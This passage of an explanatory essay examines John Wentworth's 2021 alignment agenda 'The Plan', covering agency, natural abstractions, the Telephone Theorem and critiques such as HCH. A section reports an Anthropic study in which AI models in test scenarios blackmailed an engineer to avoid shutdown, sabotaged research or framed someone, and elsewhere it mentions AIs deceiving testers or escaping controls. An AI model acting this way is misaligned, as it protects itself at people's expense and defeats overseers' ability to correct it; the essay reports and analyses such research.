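# John Wentworth's 2021 Post "The Plan" for AI Alignment

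## What the post proposes and what it assumes

"The Plan" is an essay about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published it on 10 December 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The essay also appears on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work.

Wentworth presents *The Plan* (2021) as an overview of the reasoning behind his own research priorities, and it contains no new results. In the post, he answers questions from an imagined sceptic, who asks what the plan is and why anyone should believe in it.

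The first answer in "The Plan" lists four steps. Step 1 is to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency". Step 2 is ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. Step 3 is an ellipsis, and step 4 is "profit!". The last two are a joke borrowed from the television series *South Park*, in which gnomes have a business plan with a first stage, a blank and then profit. Here they stand for everything Wentworth had not planned, such as who would run the AI and what would happen to other people's AIs. So the plan has two real steps, and most of the post is about the first.

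Wentworth adds that all of this has to happen before AGI kills everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. The fear is that such a system would pursue something other than what people want, would be very good at getting it, and would be too capable for anyone to stop. Wentworth writes for readers who already accept this danger and does not argue for it.

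Step 2 also aims the AI at human values as a whole, a choice that many alignment researchers would not make. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and argues that the differences are significant. An AI that follows instructions leaves people to decide what is good, one request at a time, while an AI that optimizes for human values takes over much of that job, and any mistake in what it learned affects everything it does. Building the second kind requires knowing what kind of thing human values are, whether a ranking of outcomes, a set of habits, or something nobody has yet described. Wentworth lists this among the open questions, using a programming term to ask what the "type signature" of human values is. Serious work on step 2 cannot begin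 without an answer, which Wentworth expects to come from step 1.

### Is a bacterium an agent?

Loosely, an agent is anything that models the world and pursues goals in it. The LessWrong post *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) calls this a slippery concept with no commonly accepted formal definition. One approach is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats something as an agent if crediting it with beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. People are the central example, but cats and countries also qualify.

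Wentworth's first question about agency is whether an *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, is an agent. He also asks whether it has a model of the world and, if so, what is in it, and whether it has a utility function or some other kind of goal.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth explains how a bacterium finds food. If a sugar cube is dropped into a pool of water, the concentration of sugar falls with distance from the cube. Measurements of that slope are extremely noisy at the scale of a bacterium, so the cell compares them over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration is trending upwards. When the trend turns down, it stops, tumbles in place and heads off in a random direction. This brings a whole tray of bacteria to the sugar fairly quickly. Wentworth says the cell records the trend in chemical tags on a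 sensor molecule at its surface. Contact with sugar adds tags, and an adaptation mechanism returns their number to a baseline if the concentration merely stays high. The number of tags therefore tracks whether the concentration is rising or falling.

Biologists describe the cell as an agent that collects information, keeps an internal model and makes decisions. Their equations, however, contain only rules for how the amount of each chemical changes given the amounts of the others, and no models or decisions appear in them. A computer can easily run those rules, but nobody has a procedure that takes them as input and returns the cell's world model and goal.

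A world model is whatever inside a system stands in for the outside well enough to support predictions. The tags on the sensor are a candidate. Then again, the metal strip in an old thermostat also tracks its surroundings, and few people would credit a thermostat with a model of the room. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. In the standard theory an ideal agent scores each available action *a* by its expected utility,

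EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and so belongs to the world model. U is the goal. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

Part of the trouble is that it is easy to write down a U for the bacterium. "Sugar at the cell's location" predicts its movements in the dish quite well, but so do "number of descendants", which we would expect from evolution, and the bare tumbling rule, which does not refer to outcomes. These descriptions would predict different behavior around a decoy chemical that triggers the sugar sensor without feeding the cell. Watching the cell in ordinary conditions does not show which of them, if any, is *the* goal.

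Neural networks raise the same difficulty with more at stake. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output by arithmetic. To train one, engineers run it on examples, measure the error, calculate which small change to each number would reduce that error, make the changes, and repeat this a huge number of times. Nobody writes the network's concepts or goals into it. Interpretability research tries to find out afterwards what the network's internal parts represent and do. Wentworth compares this field to biology, because a person cannot understand a bacterium or a network by staring at the low-level details. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes, and a network has far more numbers than that.

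Two other questions in *The Plan* apply the bacterium question to neural networks. The first is whether a trained network contains smaller agents and, if so, what goals they have. The second is whether anyone can work out the objective a network has learned and compare it with the one its engineers trained it on. A network that has learned to do a task might score as well in training as one that has learned to impress whoever grades the task, and the difference between them is a large part of the alignment problem.

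### One theory for bacteria, markets and machines

Wentworth's interest in agency also came from financial markets, where he found a gap in the standard theory. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that if nobody can extract free money from a system through trades, the system behaves like an expected-utility maximizer. Financial markets are notoriously hard to extract free money from, so by this reasoning a market should have a utility function. Wentworth told Filan that he looked for that function and came across an existing result in economics, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market need not have a utility function.

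The reason is that a market's preferences can depend on its history. Suppose two traders hold a total of 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. The first always keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the second does the reverse. If they are equally rich, half of the total wealth is in each stock, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trading has left the first trader with seven-ninths of the wealth, two-thirds of the total is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but a single smooth utility function over those holdings would allow only one exchange rate. The coherence theorems tacitly assume that preferences do not depend on history, an assumption that markets violate.

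Filan asked Wentworth why he didn't study ideal agents directly, since the AI that people fear will be very powerful and so presumably closer to an ideal agent than to *E. coli*. Wentworth agreed that the ideal matters as the limiting case that real agents approach, but he argued that people need examples to find the right mathematics and do not find it by searching blindly through possible theorems. When a real system such as a market fails to match the theory of ideal agents, he said, something is probably wrong with the theory.

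This seems right, and the market example does expose a fault in a well-known piece of mathematics. But it does not show that a single better theory could cover bacteria, markets, people and machines, and the plan depends heavily on such a theory existing. In the interview, Wentworth argued that the intuition of agency must come from somewhere, and that people can understand mathematically anything they can understand intuitively. This argument is rather hasty. If Dennett is right, "agent" might be a label for cases where a certain shortcut in prediction works, and the shortcut could work for different reasons in a cell and in a stock exchange. Step 1 would then produce several partial theories, and it is unclear whether those would be enough for step 2.

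### The field in 2021

Others wanted a theory of agents before Wentworth did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had worked on one for years under the name "agent foundations". It set out a technical agenda in December 2014. In the autumn of 2018 its researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency", the part of MIRI's work closest to Wentworth's own.

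Textbook theory treats an agent rather like someone playing a video game. Information comes in, commands go out, and nothing in the game can reach the player. A real agent is inside the game. It is smaller than the world it has to model, it consists of the same stuff, and the world can alter it. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting puzzles under four headings:

- decision theory, or how to choose when the chooser is part of the world under consideration;
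- embedded world-models, or how to represent a world larger than oneself;
- robust delegation, or how to create a successor that keeps one's goals;
- subsystem alignment, or how to stop one's own parts from working against the whole.

If *E. coli* is an agent at all, it is plainly an embedded one.

Wentworth says he criticizes MIRI in particular because he considers it the best organization at this sort of work. In his view, its questions had mostly been about how to build an AGI with certain desirable properties, such as values that stay the same when the AI modifies itself, and understanding agents in general came second. As an example, he points to MIRI's proof-based decision theories, in which an agent chooses by proving theorems about its options, and argues that nobody who wanted to understand the decisions of an *E. coli* would start there.

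His other example is MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which copy themselves until they fill their environment. To Wentworth, this looks like a first model of evolution that researchers could develop by starting with perfect copying, adding small mutations, and comparing the results with how evolution behaves. MIRI instead framed the problem in terms of proof systems that prove things about their successors, which is useful for designing an AI with provable guarantees but for little else. He acknowledges that this criticism fits some people at MIRI far better than others, and that its agent-foundations team had been moving towards his outlook, especially since "Embedded Agency".

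Other alignment researchers were also discussing agency that winter. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) describes a series of raw chat logs, then being published, in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and other researchers. The opening conversations were about how easily a powerful AGI could avoid "consequentialism", meaning choosing actions for their outcomes. Six days before *The Plan* appeared, Kokotajlo's *Agency* (2021) began a LessWrong series on what agency is and why it matters.

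Wentworth had described his own situation three weeks earlier in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, had never been to graduate school, and had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018. Since late 2019 he had received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he rated as the best grantmaker for this kind of work, and he expected to make about $90,000 that year. He called the field "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers lacked even a shared idea of what the problems were. He warned newcomers that they would therefore have to write at length about their strategy and the intuitions behind it, because they couldn't expect colleagues to share their starting point, and *The Plan* seems to follow this advice.

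### The earlier posts on abstraction

By December 2021, Wentworth had spent about two years studying abstraction, by which he means summarizing a system using only the information that matters for predicting distant parts of the world. He was trying to turn the theory into efficient algorithms. *The Plan* relies on that earlier work but explains little of it.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether ordinary AI training might produce an aligned system without special effort, and put the chance at roughly 10%. The more lasting part of the post is its account of why an AI might share human concepts. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain every fact about the trees, but nothing in it would mark out which molecules make up a tree. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have one neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to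 trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Noise drowns out any effect that the exact positions of the molecules in a trunk have on things far away, but a much smaller summary of the tree is still useful for predicting those things. Any predictor with limited capacity therefore has reason to keep the summary and discard the rest.

It is much less clear whether this extends from trees to human values. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain some simple representation of human values. He was more careful in the comments, where he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. This uncertainty is a concern because the plan ends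 in value learning.

A reader's comment on the 2020 post uses the full phrase "natural abstraction hypothesis", but the post itself does not. Wentworth used the phrase in a title on 6 April 2021. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the idea into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth wrote that the project's "holy grail" would be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that reliably identifies the abstractions in an environment and expresses them in a standard format. He gave himself six months to concentrate on the project and reported back that September in *Project Update* (2021). The same month he proposed a programme of selection theorems, which are results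 about the structure that evolution or training tends to produce. *The Plan* incorporates both lines of work.

### Where interpretability fits

In the 2021 version of Wentworth's plan, the goal is value learning, and interpretability is a useful byproduct. Readers who know the agenda from its later versions can easily misread this. Wentworth expected the work on abstraction to yield very strong interpretability tools in the nearer term, and hoped that other engineers would apply them while he moved on to other things. He would have made interpretability his own main focus if he had learned AGI was two years away.

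*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) has a different second step. Clearing up the confusions is meant to make interpretability work robustly. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, which need not be human values as a whole. They would "Retarget the Search" by writing that target into the AI's internals, so that its existing problem-solving ability works towards it.

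A version of this idea predates 2023. *Alignment By Default* described a scenario in which researchers find human values inside a trained network and use what they find. Wentworth thought it unlikely to be so simple, partly because nobody knew the type signature of human values, and in 2021 he put that question on the list for step 1.

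## The reasoning behind the two steps

Engineers rarely settle what a thing is before they start building it. They make a version, see what goes wrong and fix it. The imagined sceptic in *The Plan* asks why alignment should be any different, and Wentworth's answer contains most of the case for step 1. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

1. Building, testing and revising helps only if people can tell whether the latest version is closer to the goal.
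2. In alignment, the measures anyone can take today are proxies, and better scores on them would not bring an aligned AGI meaningfully closer.
3. Nobody knows which questions, approximations or subproblems will still matter for new kinds of system.
4. Therefore almost all the available gains come from becoming less confused, and researchers should work on that for as long as they can.

Wentworth illustrates the second premise with gliders. Their builders can keep increasing the range, and every flight gives them a measurable result to improve on, but better gliders will never reach the moon. He illustrates the third by contrasting alignment research with satellite launches. Launch engineers know how to divide up the job and what they can safely ignore, and they are fairly confident that this knowledge will hold for the next mission, while an alignment researcher may have an approximation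 that works for one class of neural network but little reason to expect it to work for a bacterium or for future networks.

Step 1 still involves plenty of engineering. Failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and Wentworth wanted a similar practical goal, the abstraction thermometer, to drive his own theorizing. He also counted the gap between theory and practice as part of the confusion, because a theory that fails in practice has left something out. But he objected to iterating on alignment schemes themselves. Builders who want to get from castles to skyscrapers learn far more from testing beams and columns under load than from stacking stone higher.

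The premises don't fully support the conclusion. If the present measures are bad, better ones might come from work on today's AI systems as easily as from a theory of agency. *The Plan − 2023 Version* has an argument that mostly avoids this problem. It argues that people develop most technology by iteration, so the problems iteration can fix will get fixed anyway, and anyone who wants to change the outcome should work on the rest. Those include faults nobody notices, since a team that missed a fault in ten rounds of testing will probably miss it in the next ten. Training on human approval makes this worse by rewarding a system for hiding its faults from the people who rate it. An AI might also deceive its testers deliberately, or improve so suddenly that earlier versions are a poor guide and there is only one attempt.

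This argument is more convincing because it requires only that iteration has predictable gaps, not that iteration is useless. It is also compatible with finding new ways to detect faults in existing systems, which Wentworth accepts as useful work.

### Gears-level understanding

Wentworth wants step 1 to produce a "gears-level" understanding, one that covers the parts of a system and how they produce its behavior. His example is modularity. A system is modular if its parts have many internal connections and few connections to each other, somewhat like the organs of a body. Evolved organisms and trained neural networks both tend to be modular.

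A researcher could study modularity by training many networks of different designs on different tasks, scoring how modular each one is, and fitting a curve to the results. The curve would probably predict well until somebody built a network quite unlike those in the sample. Someone who knew what causes modularity could check whether the cause was present in the new network, and could design more modular networks without trial and error.

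For questions like this one, Wentworth says, gears-level understanding mostly looks like mathematical proof, or at least informal mathematical argument. One reader commented that this restated the claim instead of arguing for it, since people have gears-level understanding of many things they haven't formalized. Darwin, for instance, explained adaptation without equations, and biologists could apply his explanation to species he had never seen.

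The post partly answers this objection in a passage the reader quoted. Wentworth wants an explanation with "the same rough shape" as a proof, not formality for its own sake. Such an explanation gives the conditions under which modularity appears and shows why each is necessary, so that people can adapt it when the conditions change. The reader was willing to withdraw the objection if nearly any reasonable argument had the right shape. But the claim would then be rather weak, and it would give no particular reason to spend years on theorems.

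Wentworth gave a better reason in 2023, with an example about eavesdropping. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and they make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. A clever adversary may still recover the secret, because correlation detects only one kind of relationship. If *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and *Y* = *X*², then the correlation between them is zero, yet *Y* reveals whether *X* is 0. The right quantity is mutual information,

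I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ],

which is zero only when the two signals are completely independent. If the engineers get this to zero, no amount of cleverness will extract anything from the leaked signal. Wentworth hopes for definitions of this quality in alignment, where the AI itself may be searching for the gap between what its designers measured and what they meant. The example shows that such definitions exist for some concepts, though "information" may well be an easier case than "goal" or "human values".

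*Agent foundations*, an essay by another researcher in the field, gives a different reason for using mathematics. Agents can be made of cells, people or circuits, so what they have in common cannot depend on the material, and researchers can study it without experimenting on any particular material. According to the essay, however, researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

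### Is "confused" the right word?

A later LessWrong post, *We are confused about agency*, disputes the refrain in its title, which is common in this field. Its author, who also works on agent foundations, is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description. Statistics, economics, decision theory and learning theory already share many concepts for describing agents, such as probability. Agency may therefore be like biological life, which has some general principles, including evolution, and many different mechanisms. Someone who does not yet know how a particular organism works is missing a detail and does not need a new framework.

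Commenters disagreed, and one pointed out that a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks through which genes regulate each other, and so lacked a fundamental concept without knowing it. This is a fair reply, and it makes the dispute hard to settle, because researchers can have trouble telling whether their field is missing a basic idea or only details.

The more practical disagreement is about what safety requires. *We are confused about agency* treats AI safety as fundamentally an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity. Engineers need to understand only the specific agent they are going to build, and designing one thing that behaves predictably is often easier than checking an arbitrary one. For example, programmers can write programs they can prove correct, even though no method can verify every possible program.

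The case for working on present-day systems is that if AGI grows out of today's neural networks, researchers can already experiment on closely related systems and don't need a theory broad enough to cover bacteria. Wentworth would answer that nobody knows whether results from these networks will carry over. One commenter made a similar point using the moon analogy, placing AI safety at about the stage of the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation, which dates from 1903. The post's author accepts that some narrower questions remain confusing, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

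### A test on Claude

Some evidence on iteration comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers had found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to train this out. The main measure was how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the new training, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

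They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in very similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), reduced it to about 1%.

The team then tried examples that were less like the test. In these, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Just 3 million tokens of these examples gave the same improvement on the honeypots. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate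 was 19%.

| Training data | Honeypot misalignment |
|---|---|
| None of the new data | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |

Although the last two rows look equally good, the models differed in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a wider range of misbehavior. Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment there, while the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

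The honeypot result supports Wentworth's second premise. A team that watched only the test score would have seen it fall from 22% to 1% and believed the problem was nearly solved, when the training had mostly taught the model to pass the test. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The advice result supports the opposite conclusion. The team found the better method by trying many datasets, without a theory of agency, and used a second measure to tell it from the worse one. It also arrived at a partial causal explanation. Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar settings the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. If so, stories about well-behaved AIs should help, and a large set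 of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

So the claim that iteration cannot yet produce meaningful progress looks too strong for models of this kind. A defender of Wentworth could reply that the audit is another proxy, and that nobody has tested whether the gains would persist in an AI that could fool the audit. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behavior, that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, and that the methods might work less well as models become more capable. These results weaken the 2021 argument more than the 2023 argument about the faults that testing misses.

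### Why aim for human values?

Wentworth says much less in favor of step 2. Asked why he chose ambitious value learning, he answers that it is the best-case outcome and that it has "ambitious" in the name. He gives his real argument in reply to the next question, about easier strategies, where he says he knew of only one main candidate without a probably fatal flaw, which he calls a Simulated Long Reflection.

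The idea is to have computers emulate people working on the alignment problem for a very long time, and then use what they come up with. If the emulation is accurate, the result should be at least as good as what those people would have achieved by working on the problem directly. Most versions involve training an AI to mimic humans. Wentworth thought the basic idea sound and was glad that others were pursuing it, but he gave three reasons for not doing so himself:

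- A general understanding of agency would apply to whatever kind of AI came along, even one very different from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, so he expected his own strategy to be more competitive.
- The simulation is more likely to work if the people it mimics are already close to solving alignment.
- On a gut level, he did not expect machine learning to emulate humans accurately enough until it was too late.

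He thought the third was probably the most important point of disagreement, but it is the only one he doesn't argue for. The first has mattered less than it might have because the leading systems of 2026 are still built around large language models. The second is a good reason to do step 1 whichever strategy one prefers.

Some readers had other, easier strategies in mind. One was working on ways to control an AI, including "myopia" (making it care only about the near future), and thought this work had already resolved its main confusions. Another replied that such controls might hold for a while, but someone would eventually loosen them or an AI would escape them, and an AI that had learned human values would then be safer.

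### The infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth thought that strategies became more likely to fail the further they moved from directly simulating people at work, and he singled out Paul Christiano's HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person who receives a question can hand parts of it to copies of herself, who can hand parts of their work to further copies, and so on without limit. Wentworth wrote that the obvious name for this structure was "The Infinite Bureaucracy", and that it would fail for the same reasons as real bureaucracies, only worse because it is infinite.

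One commenter doubted the comparison because in a bureaucracy bosses give orders and subordinates carry them out, whereas in HCH the person at each level weighs the reports and makes up her own mind. Wentworth replied that subordinates in real offices also make many judgement calls, because instructions never cover every case, and that plenty of information flows back up. He thinks bureaucracies fail because people rarely find clean ways to divide a new problem into parts, and because it is hard to judge who has done a part well without knowing the subject. Copying the person at the top does not obviously help with either difficulty, since if she cannot recognize a good answer about protein chemistry, for example, her copies can't either.

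Another commenter objected that HCH is mainly meant to let human overseers keep up with what the AI they are training knows, and was never meant to simulate a long reflection. The commenter added that in the worst case HCH also fails to let overseers keep up. The correction to the post is fair, but it does not answer the bureaucracy criticism, because an organization that cannot divide problems well would also struggle to keep up with a capable AI.

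### From human values to whatever fits

Wentworth dropped human values as the first target within a year. He had mostly ignored the main alternative, corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction by people), because lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks. He also expected an AI with human values to be corrigible anyway, insofar as humans want that.

In his December 2022 update, Wentworth said that a conversation with Yudkowsky had reversed his view of the second point. If humans value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to specify human values mathematically must also specify corrigibility, so the problem is unavoidable. Wentworth looked again at MIRI's old negative results on corrigibility and found them unimpressive. He also found Yudkowsky's argument that corrigibility might be a natural concept, because an error-prone AI building another AI would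 have its own reasons to want something like it. A commenter thought this argument was circular, since an AI without the concept would build its successor in some other way.

Wentworth concluded that researchers should find out which targets an AI's own concepts can express, whether human values, corrigibility, the user's intention or something else, and choose among those. He did not adopt corrigibility as his new target, and human values remained the long-term aim. His daily work did not change, because he thought all of these targets required understanding abstraction.

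Wentworth had proposed a way to use such a target, "Retarget the Search", earlier that year in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumed that the AI has an internal concept corresponding to a suitable target, and a general-purpose search process that can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

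If the method worked, researchers would set an AI's goal directly instead of hoping that training had instilled the right one. They would still have to choose the goal, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal would be fatal. He also guessed that an AI's concepts would express "user intention" more easily than "human values", which fits his later change of position.

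Several commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted the second assumption because search is slow without shortcuts, and good shortcuts tend to suit one goal. If a chess program had to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its knowledge of which positions win would be of little use. Wentworth answered that a system can generate shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also gave a human example, a colleague whose job had included resolving neighbors' complaints, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Something in that colleague's head could evidently take on new goals.

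Taking on a new task for an afternoon is much easier than taking on a new purpose for life. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) imagined editing a person on a desert island to spend 50 years on a single problem in number theory. The person would eventually wonder why they were doing this, and it would be hard to remove that habit without damaging the open-ended curiosity the problem demands. Another commenter was more hopeful because people can make decent plans for goals they do not have, which suggests that planning is fairly separate from wanting. The desert-island example seems closer to what alignment needs, since the new goal would have to last through everything the AI later learned.

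The first assumption also met an objection in the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*. A tree is much the same whoever looks at it, but love, humor and perhaps consciousness may depend on having a mind built like a human one. These concepts might not be natural at all for an AI with a different architecture. The objection is only partly convincing, because people are part of the world that an AI has to predict, and representing what they love and laugh at should help a model that learns from human writing.

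The commenter's harder point to answer was that the way human values develop as people learn and reflect also seems to depend on how human minds work, so an AI might understand today's values very well and still extend them in a direction no human would. Researchers could instead aim the AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but the commenter doubted that an AI would form that concept without being taught it, or that anyone would know how to connect it to the search. Another reader added that a mind built like ours would be more likely to have the concept, but that this wouldn't improve the chances of being able to point at it, which the reader thought a good outcome depends on.

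## The research steps: measuring abstractions, then selection theorems

Wentworth first wanted to build an instrument that recognizes concepts. With it, people could look inside an AI and settle whether it has a concept of love or of human values. The roadmap in *The Plan* starts with this work on abstraction and moves on to selection theorems, which he expected to take him most of the way to the goal.

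### Why start with abstraction?

His reason is that progress on many other problems depends on solving this one. To claim that a network contains no agents, a researcher needs a rule for which parts of the network could count as a thing. Predicting whether an AI's notion of "car" will match ours requires knowing what sorts of things appear in world models.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* gives an example about values. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that it is. But "the tree" is a summary inside the planter's head, and nobody has a general method for connecting such a summary to the physical stuff it stands for.

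Wentworth reasons that a problem blocking so many others probably also blocks some he hasn't thought of. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of his agenda by three other researchers, calls this argument plausible but not conclusive. It points out that probability theory formally rests on measure theory, yet people do a lot of useful probability without it. Similarly, researchers might be able to study agents without a definition of "tree". The case for starting with abstraction seems stronger for interpretability, where much of the work is matching a network's concepts to human ones.

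### What the thermometer would do

The abstraction thermometer would take a simulated environment or a trained network as input and output the natural abstractions in it. Wentworth compares it to the introduction of the thermometer in the study of heat. A researcher could use it to test whether a network has learned the concept of a tree, or whether "human" is a natural abstraction, and get a measured quantity rather than a yes or no.

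In 2023 he described how a similar device, a "pragmascope", would work. Researchers would train a network on the environment they want to study, identify the internal structures that match natural abstractions, and translate those structures into a standard form. Identifying them is the hard part, and would require a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Interpretability researchers currently have to guess which parts of a network represent concepts, perhaps single neurons or combinations of neurons, and they often find that one part responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they guessed the wrong parts.

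Measuring abstractions by brute force would be far too slow. A computer that stored a probability for every possible combination of states of the patches of wood in a chair would need 10¹⁰⁰ numbers for only 100 patches with 10 states each. Wentworth needed a way to find the information that matters far away without doing this calculation, and his best result before *The Plan* was a step towards one.

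### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. *The Telephone Theorem* uses the game as an analogy for physics. Physical influences are local, so information about a hot toaster reaches a distant sensor only through many layers of air, each of which passes information to the next.

Call the messages M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, where each depends on the past only through the one before it. Mutual information, the measure from the eavesdropping example, then obeys

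I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).

In words, no step can add information about the start. The amount can only fall or stay level, and it cannot go below zero, so it must approach some limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Wentworth then asks what it takes for a step to lose nothing at all. There must be some feature of Mₙ that fixes a corresponding feature of Mₙ₊₁ with certainty,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁),

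and this feature must contain everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. He calls such a link a deterministic constraint. A conserved quantity, one that keeps the same value from step to step, is the simplest example.

Here is an illustration that is not from Wentworth's post. The first message consists of two independent fair bits. At every step the first bit passes through perfectly, while the second flips with probability 0.1. After *n* steps the second bit differs from its original value with probability *p* = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, and the information that remains about the start is

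2 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This is about 1.53 bits after one step, 1.08 after five and 1.01 after ten, and it tends to 1. After many steps, one can learn only the value of the first bit, because the second is effectively lost.

A box of gas behaves similarly if the messages are snapshots of all its molecules at successive moments. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so even a tiny initial error soon ruins a detailed forecast. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay fixed, and after a short time only they help with prediction. Wentworth points out in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that this is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person. He takes the gas as a model case of a natural abstraction because the reason for using "energy" depends mostly on the gas rather than on the mind studying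 it.

The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first one, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. No single string reliably preserves the original length, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next because the errors increasingly cancel out. Some information about the first string therefore persists through every generation.

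### How much does the theorem prove?

One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics nearly tautological. The feature that survives can always be the full set of probabilities for M₀ given Mₙ. This contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₀, and information cannot keep decreasing forever, but neither fact is surprising. People want something like "energy" or "length", and the reader had no idea how to find such quantities in an unfamiliar system.

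This criticism is mostly right about the theorem as a finished result, but Wentworth valued it mainly as a guide to computation. Looking for constraints between neighboring layers is far easier than calculating how each part of a large system affects every distant part.

*Natural Abstractions* formally proves the theorem but argues that Wentworth read too much into it. He had described the claim that a small summary is enough at a distance as "basically proven", but the paper points out that the theorem does not address the summary's size. The theorem also covers only the limit of infinite distance. Most of the concepts people use are like the speed of a spinning gear, which is useful to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise by the time anything reaches another galaxy.

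The choice of variables also causes trouble. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, knowing one particle's position gives some information about the other's. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and knowing one of those quantities gives no information about the other. The shared information disappears even though the physical system is the same. An abstraction that depends on which variables someone chose is not as natural as the theory needs it to be.

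### Would a thermometer be too slow?

A reader of *The Plan* doubted that anyone could build an efficient thermometer, because searching a system for agents or abstractions seemed to them like a typical NP-hard problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Engineers often solve such problems anyway because the cases they meet in practice are easy. But an agent might benefit from being hard to find, so the cases that matter most could be the ones no fast method can solve.

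The local search for constraints partly answers the first half of this objection, since it avoids the most demanding calculation, but it does little about the second half. An example in *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the difficulty, though it concerns a different problem. Cryptographers use scrambling functions that are easy to apply and practically impossible to undo. By the measure in the Telephone Theorem, a scrambled message contains all the information in the original, yet nobody can read it. An AI's concepts could match ours perfectly by this measure and still be useless to an interpretability researcher. A theory that measures only information cannot distinguish a legible network from one whose goals are hidden.

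### What are selection theorems for?

An abstraction thermometer would show which concepts a system has. Wentworth also wanted to know why systems turn out the way they do, and selection theorems would show which properties follow from which selection pressures.

His starting point is that real searches do not find just any good solution. Picture every possible setting of a network's numbers as a point on a landscape where height stands for performance. Training moves uphill and stops near a peak, or optimum. Wentworth expects it to stop at a peak with two features:

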